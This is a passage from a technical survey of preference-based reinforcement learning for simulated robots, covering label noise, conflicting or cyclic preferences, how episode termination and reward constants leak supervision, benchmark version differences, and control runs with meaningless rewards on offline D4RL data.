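This kind of filter relies on the reward network's predictions, which are poor at the start of training. RIME therefore trains the reward network during the warm-up phase to predict the artificial exploration reward. Cheng and colleagues had noticed that PEBBLE's performance dropped sharply when the agent switched from that reward to the learned one, especially with noisy labels. PEBBLE starts a new critic at that point, and if the reward network was fitted to wrong labels, the critic learns from wrong rewards. RIME keeps both the critic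 and the reward network from the warm-up, which made the drop smaller.

RIME was tested on three Control Suite robots and three robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting and up to 30% of labels flipped. Across five error rates, its average return was 838 on Walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, and 416 on Quadruped, compared with 209. The two methods performed about the same on Cheetah (602 and 605). SURF, RUNE and MRN, which are designed to get more out of each label, did worse than PEBBLE on all three robots. SURF, for example, uses its own reward network to label extra pairs, which may spread the teacher's errors.

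RIME still needs more labels as the error rate rises. Cheng and colleagues doubled the label budget on the walking tasks at error rates of 20% and above, which makes their main results look steadier than they would on a fixed budget. With 500 labels at every error rate, RIME's return on Walker fell from 909 at 10% to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised the return to 741.

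Simpler defences gave mixed results at the 30% error rate. Label softening again failed to help, scoring 425 on Walker against 431 for plain PEBBLE. A method that drops a fixed share of the labels with the highest loss scored 572 on Walker, well short of RIME, but nearly matched RIME on Quadruped, with 295 against 301.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The Mistake teacher is as likely to mislabel a pair showing a sprint and a fall as a pair showing two nearly identical strides. People probably make more errors on some pairs than on others, though scripted errors may not follow the same pattern as theirs. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) kept the proportion of wrong labels fixed and changed which pairs were mislabeled.

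They trained RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of labels wrong, using random errors and eight patterned kinds. Some kinds put the errors on pairs of similar clips. Others put them on pairs with very different motor torques, or on pairs to which the reward network gave almost the same score. Hybrids combined two criteria. These are the average returns for several of them at 30%, over five runs:

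| Which labels are wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with very different torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward network scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs that are similar and scored almost equally | 369 | 295 | 156 |

At the 30% rate, all eight kinds of patterned error did more damage than random errors on Cheetah and Quadruped, but six of the eight did less on Walker. Across the three robots, patterned errors were worse than random ones in 18 of 24 comparisons at this rate and 20 of 24 at the 10% rate. Standard deviations in the table range from about 70 to 230, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall from 473 to 182 on Cheetah. At the 40% rate, the same kind of error left Cheetah with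 a return of about 2, compared with 309 for random errors.

RIME's filter explains part of this. If the network gives two clips almost the same score, it predicts a probability near 0.5 for either label. The correct and wrong labels then both have a loss of about 0.69, so no loss threshold can separate them. Random errors are easier to catch because many fall on pairs that the network already ranks confidently.

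Errors on close pairs can also be less harmful, because reversing the preference between two clips of almost equal value changes the learned reward very little. Li and colleagues use this to explain why agents could still learn when the errors fell on similar clips, even at a 40% error rate on Walker and Cheetah. But clips can also have similar predicted scores because the network hasn't learned to tell them apart, and wrong labels on those pairs train it to rank them in the wrong order.

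Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which filters labels. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, and they concluded that methods without a filter can outperform it in most settings. These figures are less damaging to RIME than they sound, because four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, and RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. It did worse on Cheetah, where Cheng and colleagues had found that it had no advantage over PEBBLE even with random errors.

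The two studies also disagree about random errors on Walker. At a 30% error rate with the larger label budget, Cheng and colleagues report a return of 741 for RIME, while Li and colleagues report 363 for the same method. Their figures for Quadruped are close, at 301 and 313. Robustness to random errors therefore seems to carry over to patterned errors on some robots but not others, and on Walker, RIME's return under random errors is itself uncertain.

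A smaller experiment shows that a teacher's error rate can be a poor guide to how well an agent learns. Li and colleagues had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compare pictures of a pole balanced on a cart. The smallest model they tried was wrong on 46% of pairs, close to chance, yet the agent learned the task fairly well, with a return of −201. With random errors at the same rate, the return was −2,237. The model's mistakes were mostly on pairs of similar pictures, so the learned reward still penalised a badly tilted pole. A larger model was wrong on only 7% of pairs, and its errors did more harm than random ones (a return of −158 against −22), although the larger models had only one run each.

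### Users who want different things

Labels can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. One person may want a robot to move fast and another may want it to move smoothly. A single reward network trained on both sets of labels has to treat the disagreement as noise.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* simulates feedback with 30 scripted users. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the script rates each clip from 0 to 1 on the stability of the robot's posture, how steadily it keeps its direction and how close it stays to a target speed. For Hopper and Walker2d, it rates energy efficiency, posture and the regularity of the gait. Each user has a weight for each of the three criteria, with the weights adding up to 1, and marks a clip as good if the weighted score exceeds 0.5. The users judge clips individually rather than comparing pairs.

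A clip might be rated 0.9 for posture, 0.2 for direction and 0.3 for speed. A user who weights these at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores the clip at 0.77 and marks it good, while a user who weights them at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores it at 0.35 and marks it bad.

The paper's method, PREC, looks for groups of users with similar tastes and trains one reward network and one policy per group. It alternates between assigning each user to the network that best predicts their labels and retraining the networks on the new groups. The users' true weights are known, so the groups can be checked against them. With 50 labels per user and two groups, PREC scored 0.64 on a standard measure of how well separated the groups are, and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27.

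The paper then scores each policy by the preferences of the users it serves. With error-free labels, three or five groups gave higher satisfaction, both on average and among the worst-off 30%, than either a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user. These results largely held when B-Pref's kinds of error changed 16% or 28% of the labels. The label budgets favour pooling, since a network trained on one user's data gets only 50 or 100 labels. The simulated population is also simpler than a real one, because everyone cares about the same three features and differs only in how much.

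### Preferences that no reward can represent

Each of PREC's users has a score that a reward network could in principle learn. Some consistent sets of preferences have no such score. Suppose a teacher prefers a tall walk to a fast one, a fast walk to a stable one and a stable walk to a tall one. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score the tall walk higher than itself. Such preferences are called non-transitive, and a majority vote can produce them even if every voter's own ranking is transitive.

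A Bradley-Terry network can't represent the cyclic preference either. If the three kinds of walk come up equally often, each wins as many comparisons as it loses, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. The agent then has no reason to choose one over another, although the teacher has a clear preference in every pair.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat learning as a game between two policies. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, rather than one that maximizes reward. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), uses no reward network and scores each episode by the proportion of the agent's other recent episodes that the teacher would rank below it. On continuous control tasks, SPO learned more efficiently than methods that fit a reward and coped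 with non-transitive and noisy preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) builds two MuJoCo tasks around such preferences. In its version of Walker2d, the script classifies each moment by whether height, speed or stability stands out most, then applies the circular preference described above. The best policy spends a third of its time on each. In its version of Reacher, a jointed arm, the script favours a fingertip further from the centre and an arm position further anticlockwise. It always prefers some position further round, so the best policy keeps tracing a circle. Swamy and colleagues had used a similar preference for Ant.

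These tasks have no true return, so Colaço Carr and colleagues measured how badly a rival policy could beat each one they tested. Suppose the walker spends half its time tall, a quarter fast and a quarter stable. A rival that is always stable wins half the comparisons, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the walker's policy is some way from the best one. If the walker instead divides its time equally among the three, the same rival wins a third and loses a third, and no other rival does better.

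One study compared SPO with two versions of its own algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, which compares individual moments instead of whole episodes. Both versions learned more efficiently than SPO on both tasks, over ten runs each. This was also true when the algorithms used preference networks fitted to recorded comparisons instead of the script's exact preferences. On the 11 standard MuJoCo tasks, where the preferences came from the built-in reward, one version learned more efficiently than SPO on seven and less efficiently on one, Walker2d.

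The measure for the non-transitive tasks depends on finding a strong rival, because a poorly trained one would make a policy look better than it was. Colaço Carr and colleagues trained a rival with PPO after every 200,000 steps of learning. They chose Reacher over Ant because the estimates were more reliable there, and they checked the scores against plots of what the robots did. As the scores improved, Reacher's fingertip traced a wider circle and the walker divided its time more evenly.

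## How the environment's rules change what a return means

Even when every label is correct, an agent can learn about its task from how episodes end as well as from the teacher. In Gym, an agent that has never received a reward or a label can still discover that some positions end the episode early. Christiano and colleagues regarded these early endings as a hidden form of supervision, so they replaced them with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of heights and angles. The agent could learn about this penalty only through the labels.

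"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes similar precautions for the Atari games. The agent received no signal when it lost a life or when a game ended, so play looked like one continuous episode. The researchers also blacked out the score, and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro, because a network could have read the reward off the screen.

They also removed the penalty for motor torque, which people cannot see in a video. On Hopper the penalty is tiny. On Ant it is half the sum of the squared torques, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. With all eight motors at full strength, that comes to 4 points per step, while Ant gets 1 point per step for staying healthy and 1 point for each metre per second of speed. Two clips of Ant moving at the same speed can therefore have very different true rewards because of forces no viewer could notice.

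### The constant that labels cannot determine

Early endings cause a further problem because comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the zero point of the learned reward. Adding a constant c to the learned reward at every step adds Hc to the total of each H-step clip, so the difference between the two totals and the predicted probability stay the same.

Adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds cT to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If a fall ends the episode, T depends on what the agent does, and the constant rewards each extra step if c is positive or penalizes it if c is negative.

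If a reward network outputs −0.1 at every step, a Hopper that falls at step 50, ending the episode, gets a return of −5, while one that hops for all 1,000 steps gets −100, so the agent does better by falling. If the network outputs +0.1 instead, the returns are 5 and 100, and the agent does better by staying up. Agents usually discount later rewards, but with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, falling still gives the higher return in the negative case, about −4 compared with −10.

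The same thing can happen when the network has learned something useful. Suppose it gives 1 for a step of good hopping and −1 for a step of stumbling. Hopping for 1,000 steps earns 1,000, and stumbling for 50 steps before a fall earns −50. Subtracting 1.2 from both values changes the reward for hopping to −0.2 per step, or −200 in total, and for stumbling to −2.2 per step, or −110. The network still ranks every pair of clips correctly, but an agent that maximises its output should now fall over as soon as it can.

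The constant in the learned reward may come from the network's initial weights, the form of its last layer or a normalisation step, but not from the teacher. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to a mean of zero, which is harmless when all episodes have the same length. If episodes could end early, the same shift would give every below-average step a negative reward, and an agent facing a run of such steps could increase its return by ending the episode. A network whose last layer can output only positive numbers has the opposite bias, because every extra step adds to the return.

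Labels comparing clips of different lengths would give some information about the constant. If one clip has 50 steps and the other has 20, adding c to each step's reward changes the difference between their total rewards by 30c. Christiano and colleagues' penalty avoids the problem by making a fall lower the reward within a clip, so the teacher can prefer a clip without one.

### When survival looks like learning

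A positive constant is harder to notice than a negative one because it makes the results look better. Suppose the learned reward is +0.1 at every step, whatever the agent's speed. The agent learns to stay up for as long as possible. If it manages to stand still for a full episode, Hopper's survival bonus of 1 point per step for staying upright adds up to a true return of 1,000, or about 31 on the D4RL scale. The agent has learned from the termination condition and the constant's positive sign, but its score makes it look as though it has learned almost a third of an expert's skill from preferences.

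The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from demonstrations or preferences, warns against environments whose episodes vary in length, under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". Its simplest examples are the classic control tasks CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, the episode ends when a balanced pole falls, so an agent given any positive reward learns to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so an agent given any negative reward learns to get there quickly. An algorithm can solve either task by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

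The documentation also cites an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues (2021) with GAIL, an algorithm that learns a reward by trying to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. GAIL reached a third of expert performance without seeing any expert demonstrations. An algorithm whose built-in bias happens to suit the task can therefore beat an unbiased one, and two implementations of the same algorithm can get different scores. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a correction for the bias, but as the documentation points out, this only lets all algorithms exploit the termination condition equally well. (Agents that learn from recorded behaviour can also do well on wrong rewards, although the recordings themselves play a part there.)

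Survival bonuses can distort learning even when the agent receives the true reward. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), a Hopper agent trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. On Ant, an untrained agent has the opposite incentive, because it would get a higher return if its episode ended early. If it picks each torque at random between −1 and 1, the torque penalty averages about 1.33 points per step and the survival bonus is only 1 point, so an Ant that makes no forward progress loses about a third of a point per step.

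How much the termination condition reveals depends on the robot. Hopper's episode ends at a tilt of about 11 degrees. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page gives a limit of 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, and a permitted range of heights. Ant has limits on height but none on tilt, and HalfCheetah's episodes always run to the time limit. An average over these four robots therefore mixes tasks where termination reveals a lot with HalfCheetah, where it reveals nothing. If a method does well on Hopper and Walker2d but poorly on HalfCheetah, the termination condition is one possible reason.

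### Making every episode the same length

By default, the imitation library stops with an error when a user runs GAIL or the 2017 preference method on a task whose episodes can end early. The check doesn't apply to methods that copy an expert's actions one step at a time, since they don't learn from episode length. Users can switch the check off, and the documentation describes cases where that is reasonable, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. Staying upright is a trivial part of that task, so ending the episode at a fall helps the agent only a little, though researchers should still disclose that episodes can end early. An exception is much harder to justify for Hopper, because staying upright is a large part of what the agent has to learn.

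The "renovated" MuJoCo tasks in seals, a related project, remove episode boundaries and other side channels that carry information about the reward. The DeepMind Control Suite's walking and hopping tasks don't need this change because their episodes always run to the time limit.

Fixed-length episodes slow training compared with episodes that end early, because they include the time after a mistake, when the agent's actions no longer make much difference. If Hopper falls at step 50 of a fixed 1,000-step episode and can't get up, 95% of the recording shows it on the ground. Most clips cut at random from that recording will show only that, and the teacher may use much of the query budget comparing them.

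### What the time limit means to the agent

When an episode stops at a fixed length, the learning algorithm has to treat that ending differently from a fall that ends the episode. PPO and soft actor-critic both estimate how much reward is still to come. After such a fall there is none, so the right estimate is zero. A healthy Hopper at step 1,000 is still moving and would have kept earning reward without the time limit, so the estimate there should not be set to zero.

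The older Gym software did not clearly separate these two cases. Its successor, described in *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), uses "termination" for an ending that depends on the robot's state and "truncation" for one that depends only on the clock. The paper gives the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent can cross the line so fast that it would crash just afterwards, because nothing after the line matters. If it counts as a truncation, the agent drives as though the race will continue, which is slower but safer.

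Pardo and colleagues had shown the same contrast on Hopper, using PPO and ten runs per task. When they added the remaining time to the agent's observations and cut episodes to 300 steps, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". The extra distance raised its return, but the robot would have been on the ground a moment later. To train a robot to keep hopping indefinitely, they instead treated the end of the episode as an interruption and had the algorithm estimate the reward still to come from the last state. After training in episodes of a few hundred steps, that agent could hop for at least a million steps, or more than two simulated hours. Two agents with similar returns over 300 steps may therefore have learned very different behaviors.

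Even when all episodes have the same length, adding an arbitrary constant to the reward can change what the agent learns if the algorithm mishandles time limits. With a discount of 0.99, a constant of −0.1 per step lowers the estimated value of every state by about 10. This doesn't affect the agent's choices if the algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption. If it treats the limit as a fall, it assigns zero future reward to the last state instead of −10, and so overvalues whatever the robot was doing when time ran out. A positive constant has the opposite effect.

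This error can stay hidden early in training, because a poor Hopper usually falls long before the time limit and reaches it often only after it has improved. On Walker2d, Pardo and colleagues found that ordinary PPO at first kept up with a version that was given the remaining time, but then leveled off. They argue that the error is especially harmful for algorithms that reuse old experience, because the stored endings no longer match how often the improved agent runs out of time. They tested this only in a small grid maze, where storing more experience made learning much worse until they corrected how the limit was handled. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, and the Control Suite tasks it trains on end only when time runs out.

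### Four algorithms on two Hoppers

If Gym's Hopper and the Control Suite's Hopper test the same ability, an algorithm that does well on one should do well on the other. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) checked this in *Can we hop in general?* with four algorithms whose original papers all reported results on the Gym version. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns directly from experience. MBPO and ALM also learn to predict what the simulator will do next. DIAYN receives no reward and learns a set of "skills" that a second network can tell apart.

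They ran the three algorithms that use rewards on the standard Gym task, on a Gym task without early endings and on the Control Suite task, with 30 random seeds. They ran DIAYN only on the Control Suite task and compared its behaviour with the results in its original paper.

| | Gym | Gym without early endings | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | Similar return | Struggles |
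| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar return | No reward |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| DIAYN | Varied movements (original paper) | Not run | Mostly fixed poses |

Testing on only Gym or only the Control Suite would lead to overly broad conclusions about learning a model of the simulator. Gym results alone would suggest that it works at least as well as learning without one, and Control Suite results alone would suggest that it doesn't work at all. However, Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, a different algorithm that learns a model, performs strongly on the Control Suite's Hopper.

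The experiment included the Gym task without early endings to test whether those endings explain most of the gap. SAC and ALM did about as well on it as on the standard version. This is mildly reassuring for preference-based studies that remove early endings, because it suggests that the change need not make Hopper much harder, although MBPO's result shows that it sometimes does. The Control Suite's Hopper also has an extra joint, and a robot that falls over stays on the ground without reward until time runs out. The experiment didn't test these differences separately, so it doesn't show which matters most. Some of the gap could also come from settings that earlier researchers chose for Gym, but moderate tuning did not solve the problem for MBPO or ALM.

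DIAYN's result is more relevant to hidden supervision. In the original work, DIAYN produced a variety of moving skills without any reward. On the Control Suite, Hopper immediately took a distinctive pose and mostly held it, since static poses are easy to tell apart. Voelcker and colleagues attribute the difference to early termination, which they think the algorithm needs to work as intended. Their comparison changed the robot as well as the termination condition, so running DIAYN on Gym without early termination would have been a cleaner test.

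None of these experiments used preferences, but preference-based methods depend on the same kinds of algorithm. PEBBLE, for example, trains its agents with SAC. If SAC performs poorly on a task even with the true reward, poor results with a learned reward are weak evidence about the labels. Normalising returns doesn't solve this problem, because the reference agent performs poorly too.

Claims about "locomotion" in general therefore need more support than results from one suite. A method that wins on D4RL's Gym robots may not win on the Control Suite robots in B-Pref, or vice versa. Gym's robot models, which date from around 2012, are also unrealistic compared with actual robots, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement.

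### Scores from different versions

Even within Gym, "Hopper" has meant several slightly different tasks. By convention, Towers and colleagues explain, any change that affects a task's behaviour gets a new version number, so Hopper-v4 and Hopper-v5 are separate benchmarks. Version 1 raised the time limit for the robot tasks to 1,000 steps, and returns from version 0 therefore cannot be compared with later ones. Versions 2 to 4 mainly changed the underlying software and the options that users could set. Version 5 changed some of the rewards and one of the robots:

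| Robot | What changed between versions 4 and 5 | Are the scores comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No survival bonus on a step where the robot is unhealthy | Nearly, if a fall ends the episode |
| Walker2d | The same bonus correction; the right foot now grips as well as the left | No |
| Ant | The same bonus correction; a charge for contact forces; many more observations | No, with default settings |

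The Farama Foundation describes the old survival bonus as a bug, because robots received it on every step, healthy or not. Episodes normally end when the robot falls, so the bug affects only that last step, and the same episode scores 1 point less in version 5. The difference can be much larger in preference experiments that remove early endings. If the code ignores the end-of-episode signal and keeps the simulation running, the robot in older versions of Hopper keeps collecting 1 point per step while it lies on the ground. If it falls at step 50, it collects about 950 points this way, nearly as much as it would get by standing still for the whole episode. A scripted teacher that uses this reward would also give a fallen robot the same bonus as an upright one.

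The change to Walker2d affects the physics. In versions 2 to 4, the robot's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, so the right foot slides less easily. A policy trained in version 5 has therefore learned to walk with more grip on the right foot than one trained in an earlier version.

On Ant, the new contact penalty is at most 0.039 per step, or 39 points over a full episode, because the formula limits each of the 78 force readings to between −1 and 1 and multiplies the sum of their squares by 0.0005. The bigger change is that the agent now observes those readings by default, which raises the number of observations from 27 to 105 and enlarges the input of any reward network that uses them. Researchers can switch off both the penalty and the extra observations. Older Ant results have a separate problem, because some combinations of Ant-v3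 and earlier with newer simulator software reported every contact force as zero.

Dividing by a reference return makes scores from different versions comparable only if each reference agent was trained and tested in the same version as the agent being scored. On its *MuJoCo* page, the Farama Foundation recommends version 5 for new work and keeps versions 2 to 4 available so that researchers can reproduce old results. It also warns that the simulator's behaviour varies slightly between releases because the order of its floating-point calculations changes. To repeat a run exactly, a researcher would need the simulator's release number as well as the task version and the random seed.

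## Offline datasets and control runs with meaningless rewards

Some preference-based research trains the agent on an offline dataset, usually D4RL, and runs the simulator only at the end, to measure the finished policy's true return. Every method starts from the same recorded data, but it contains a lot of information about how to walk and hop, so an agent can score well even if its learned reward is useless.

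### From recordings to a policy

D4RL has five datasets for each of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The "random" dataset records an agent acting at random, and "expert" records a fully trained soft actor-critic agent. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that "medium" comes from an agent that stopped training at about a third of expert performance, "medium-replay" holds the experience that agent gathered during training, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert recordings.

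Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow the usual procedure in *PrefMoE*. They train a reward network on 2,000 labelled pairs of clips from the recordings, then use it to replace the true reward at every step in the dataset with a learned one. They then train a policy on the relabelled recordings using implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common choice of offline algorithm.

Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour because they cannot check their value estimates by trying actions. For example, if the recordings show Hopper pushing gently in some position but never at full torque, the critic still estimates the value of full torque, and may greatly overestimate it. An online agent would try the action, fall over and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't, so its policy would learn to favour full torque. To prevent this, offline algorithms train only on recorded actions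 or give low values to actions that lead away from the recordings, an approach researchers call pessimism.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is a simple example. It trains the policy to copy recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here R is the return that followed the recorded action, V is AWR's estimate of the average return from that state, and λ controls how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every weight is 1. AWR then copies good and bad actions alike, which is known as behavioural cloning.

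### Replacing the true reward with a constant

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tests how much the reward matters on D4RL. Shin, Dragan and Brown trained agents on the true reward, on a reward of zero at every step, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. The returns below are for AWR, averaged over three random seeds. For comparison, a policy that acts at random gets −285.8 on HalfCheetah and 18.3 on Hopper.

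| Dataset | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-random | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 | 4.6% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0% |
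| Hopper-medium-replay | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 | 1.2% |
| Hopper-expert | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0% |

The last column measures how much performance falls without the true reward:

$$\text{degradation} = 100\% \times \frac{\max(T - B,\ 0)}{T - W}$$

T is the return with the true reward, and B and W are the highest and lowest of the returns for the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy. For HalfCheetah-medium, (T − B) / (T − W) is (4,096.0 − 3,984.4) / (4,096.0 + 285.8), or 2.5%.

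Training with the constant reward gave better results than training with the true reward on five of the ten datasets. It also gave better results than the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, which fits what Shin and colleagues say about early termination. Hopper's average reward is positive, so AWR gives more weight to actions followed by many further steps than to actions soon followed by a fall.

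The rows for expert data are weaker evidence. With the true reward, AWR earned 571.7 on Hopper-expert and 467.8 on HalfCheetah-expert, while D4RL's reference experts earn about 3,234 and 12,135. AWR was already performing poorly with the true reward, so removing it could not lower the returns much. The table also does not report the spread between seeds.

For their main experiments on learning from preferences, Shin and colleagues kept only tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more. These were two mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen task and one locomotion dataset, HalfCheetah-random, which barely qualified. (The workshop draft, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, set the threshold at 25%.) Even on HalfCheetah-random, the true reward helped AWR very little. The returns of 11.0 and −48.3 correspond to D4RL scores of about 2.4 and 1.9 out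 of 100.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Some of these results may reflect the limits of AWR, because an agent that makes little use of its reward will do about as well without it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training five other offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets with ten seeds per setting. They used three wrong rewards: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The reversed reward penalises Hopper for staying upright and for moving forward.

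These are some of the D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, with imitation for comparison:

| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
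| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper-medium, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards did better than agents trained on the true one. They also did far better than imitation, so copying the recordings can't fully explain their performance.

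The way the recordings end explains the rest. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so the dataset contains nothing about what happens afterwards. An agent must therefore avoid falling to stay in situations that the recordings cover. In Hopper-medium, an episode's score rose almost in proportion to its length, which Li, Misra and colleagues call a length bias. Most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets have this bias, although it is weaker in medium-replay.

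A pessimistic algorithm exploits this bias because it accounts for later penalties when choosing an action. Suppose the recordings contain two actions for some position. Hopper kept going after the first, but the recording ended ten steps after the second. With all rewards set to zero, a penalty of 100 for leaving the recorded data, and a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 0 and the second about −90. The algorithm chooses the first, while imitation copies each action as often as it appears.

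Li, Misra and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde{r}}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\pi \text{ ever leaves the recorded data}) = 0$$

The first term is the expected discounted return of policy π under the wrong reward $\tilde{r}$. The wrong reward affects only the choice among policies that stay within the data. If all of those policies are good, even a reversed reward leads to a good policy. The tendency to stay within the data is called a "survival instinct".

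The amount of pessimism needed depends on the reward. With the sign reversed, hopping at 2 metres per second earns about −3 per step, or −300 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent will keep hopping only if the algorithm treats leaving the data as worse than that. Less pessimistic algorithms were less robust. On Walker2d-medium, IQL scored 78.4 with the true reward and 62.8 with zero reward, while another algorithm, CQL, fell from 81.4 to 2.0.

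An agent can also survive without hopping forward. On Hopper-random, ATAC trained on the reversed reward scored 30.5, and its episodes lasted 959 steps on average. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode scores about 31, so the agent had probably learned to do little more than stand. Trained on the true reward, it scored only 5.6 and fell after about 79 steps.

HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so the data have no length bias, and a policy can stay within the data by behaving like any part of the recordings. On HalfCheetah-medium, where the recordings are all of similar quality, training with wrong rewards gave about the same score as imitation. The medium-expert recordings range from very poor to expert, and ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones. On HalfCheetah-expert, where nearly all the recorded behavior is good, training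 with the wrong rewards gave scores between 92 and 93.

Two choices in the experiment probably helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, picking the setting with the best true score. Someone who had only a wrong reward could not do this. The researchers also removed the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. With those steps included, an agent could have stayed within the recorded data by falling over.

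### What a preference method's score needs beside it

Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to distinguish how much of an agent's performance comes from the reward and how much from the data. In preference-based research, each control run rules out a different explanation for a good score. Plain imitation measures the score an agent can get by copying the data. Training with a zero reward adds the effect of pessimism, and training with a positive constant reward adds any benefit from making episodes last longer. Random rewards test whether the algorithm can still score well when the reward varies but carries no information about the task.

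Shin and colleagues trained agents on Hopper-medium with rewards learned from preferences, using five ways of choosing the pairs. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward gives 100, these agents scored between 89 and 94. On the same scale, the returns in their table work out to 83 for the zero reward and 104 for the constant reward, so an agent trained with a constant reward, which contains no information from the teacher, outscored all five.

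Yuan and colleagues' *PrefMoE* has no such controls in its main results. It compares four reward models on six D4RL locomotion datasets, using human labels from 100 crowdworkers. The IQL results from Li, Misra and colleagues give a rough idea of what the controls might have shown:

| Dataset | Imitation | Zero reward | True reward | Plain reward network | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 56.5 | 94.8 | 69.9 | 83.7 |
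| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 36.1 | 43.7 | 35.0 | 56.3 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 103.0 | 106.2 | 111.0 | 96.4 | 108.4 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 15.5 | 57.7 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 52.8 | 109.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 16.5 | 61.0 | 27.5 | 85.8 |

The last two columns come from Yuan and colleagues and the other three from Li, Misra and colleagues. On both HalfCheetah datasets, the plain reward network scored about the same as imitation, so its learned reward may have contributed nothing. PrefMoE scored well above imitation on five of the six datasets, and its 85.8 on Hopper-medium-replay would be hard to explain without a useful reward.

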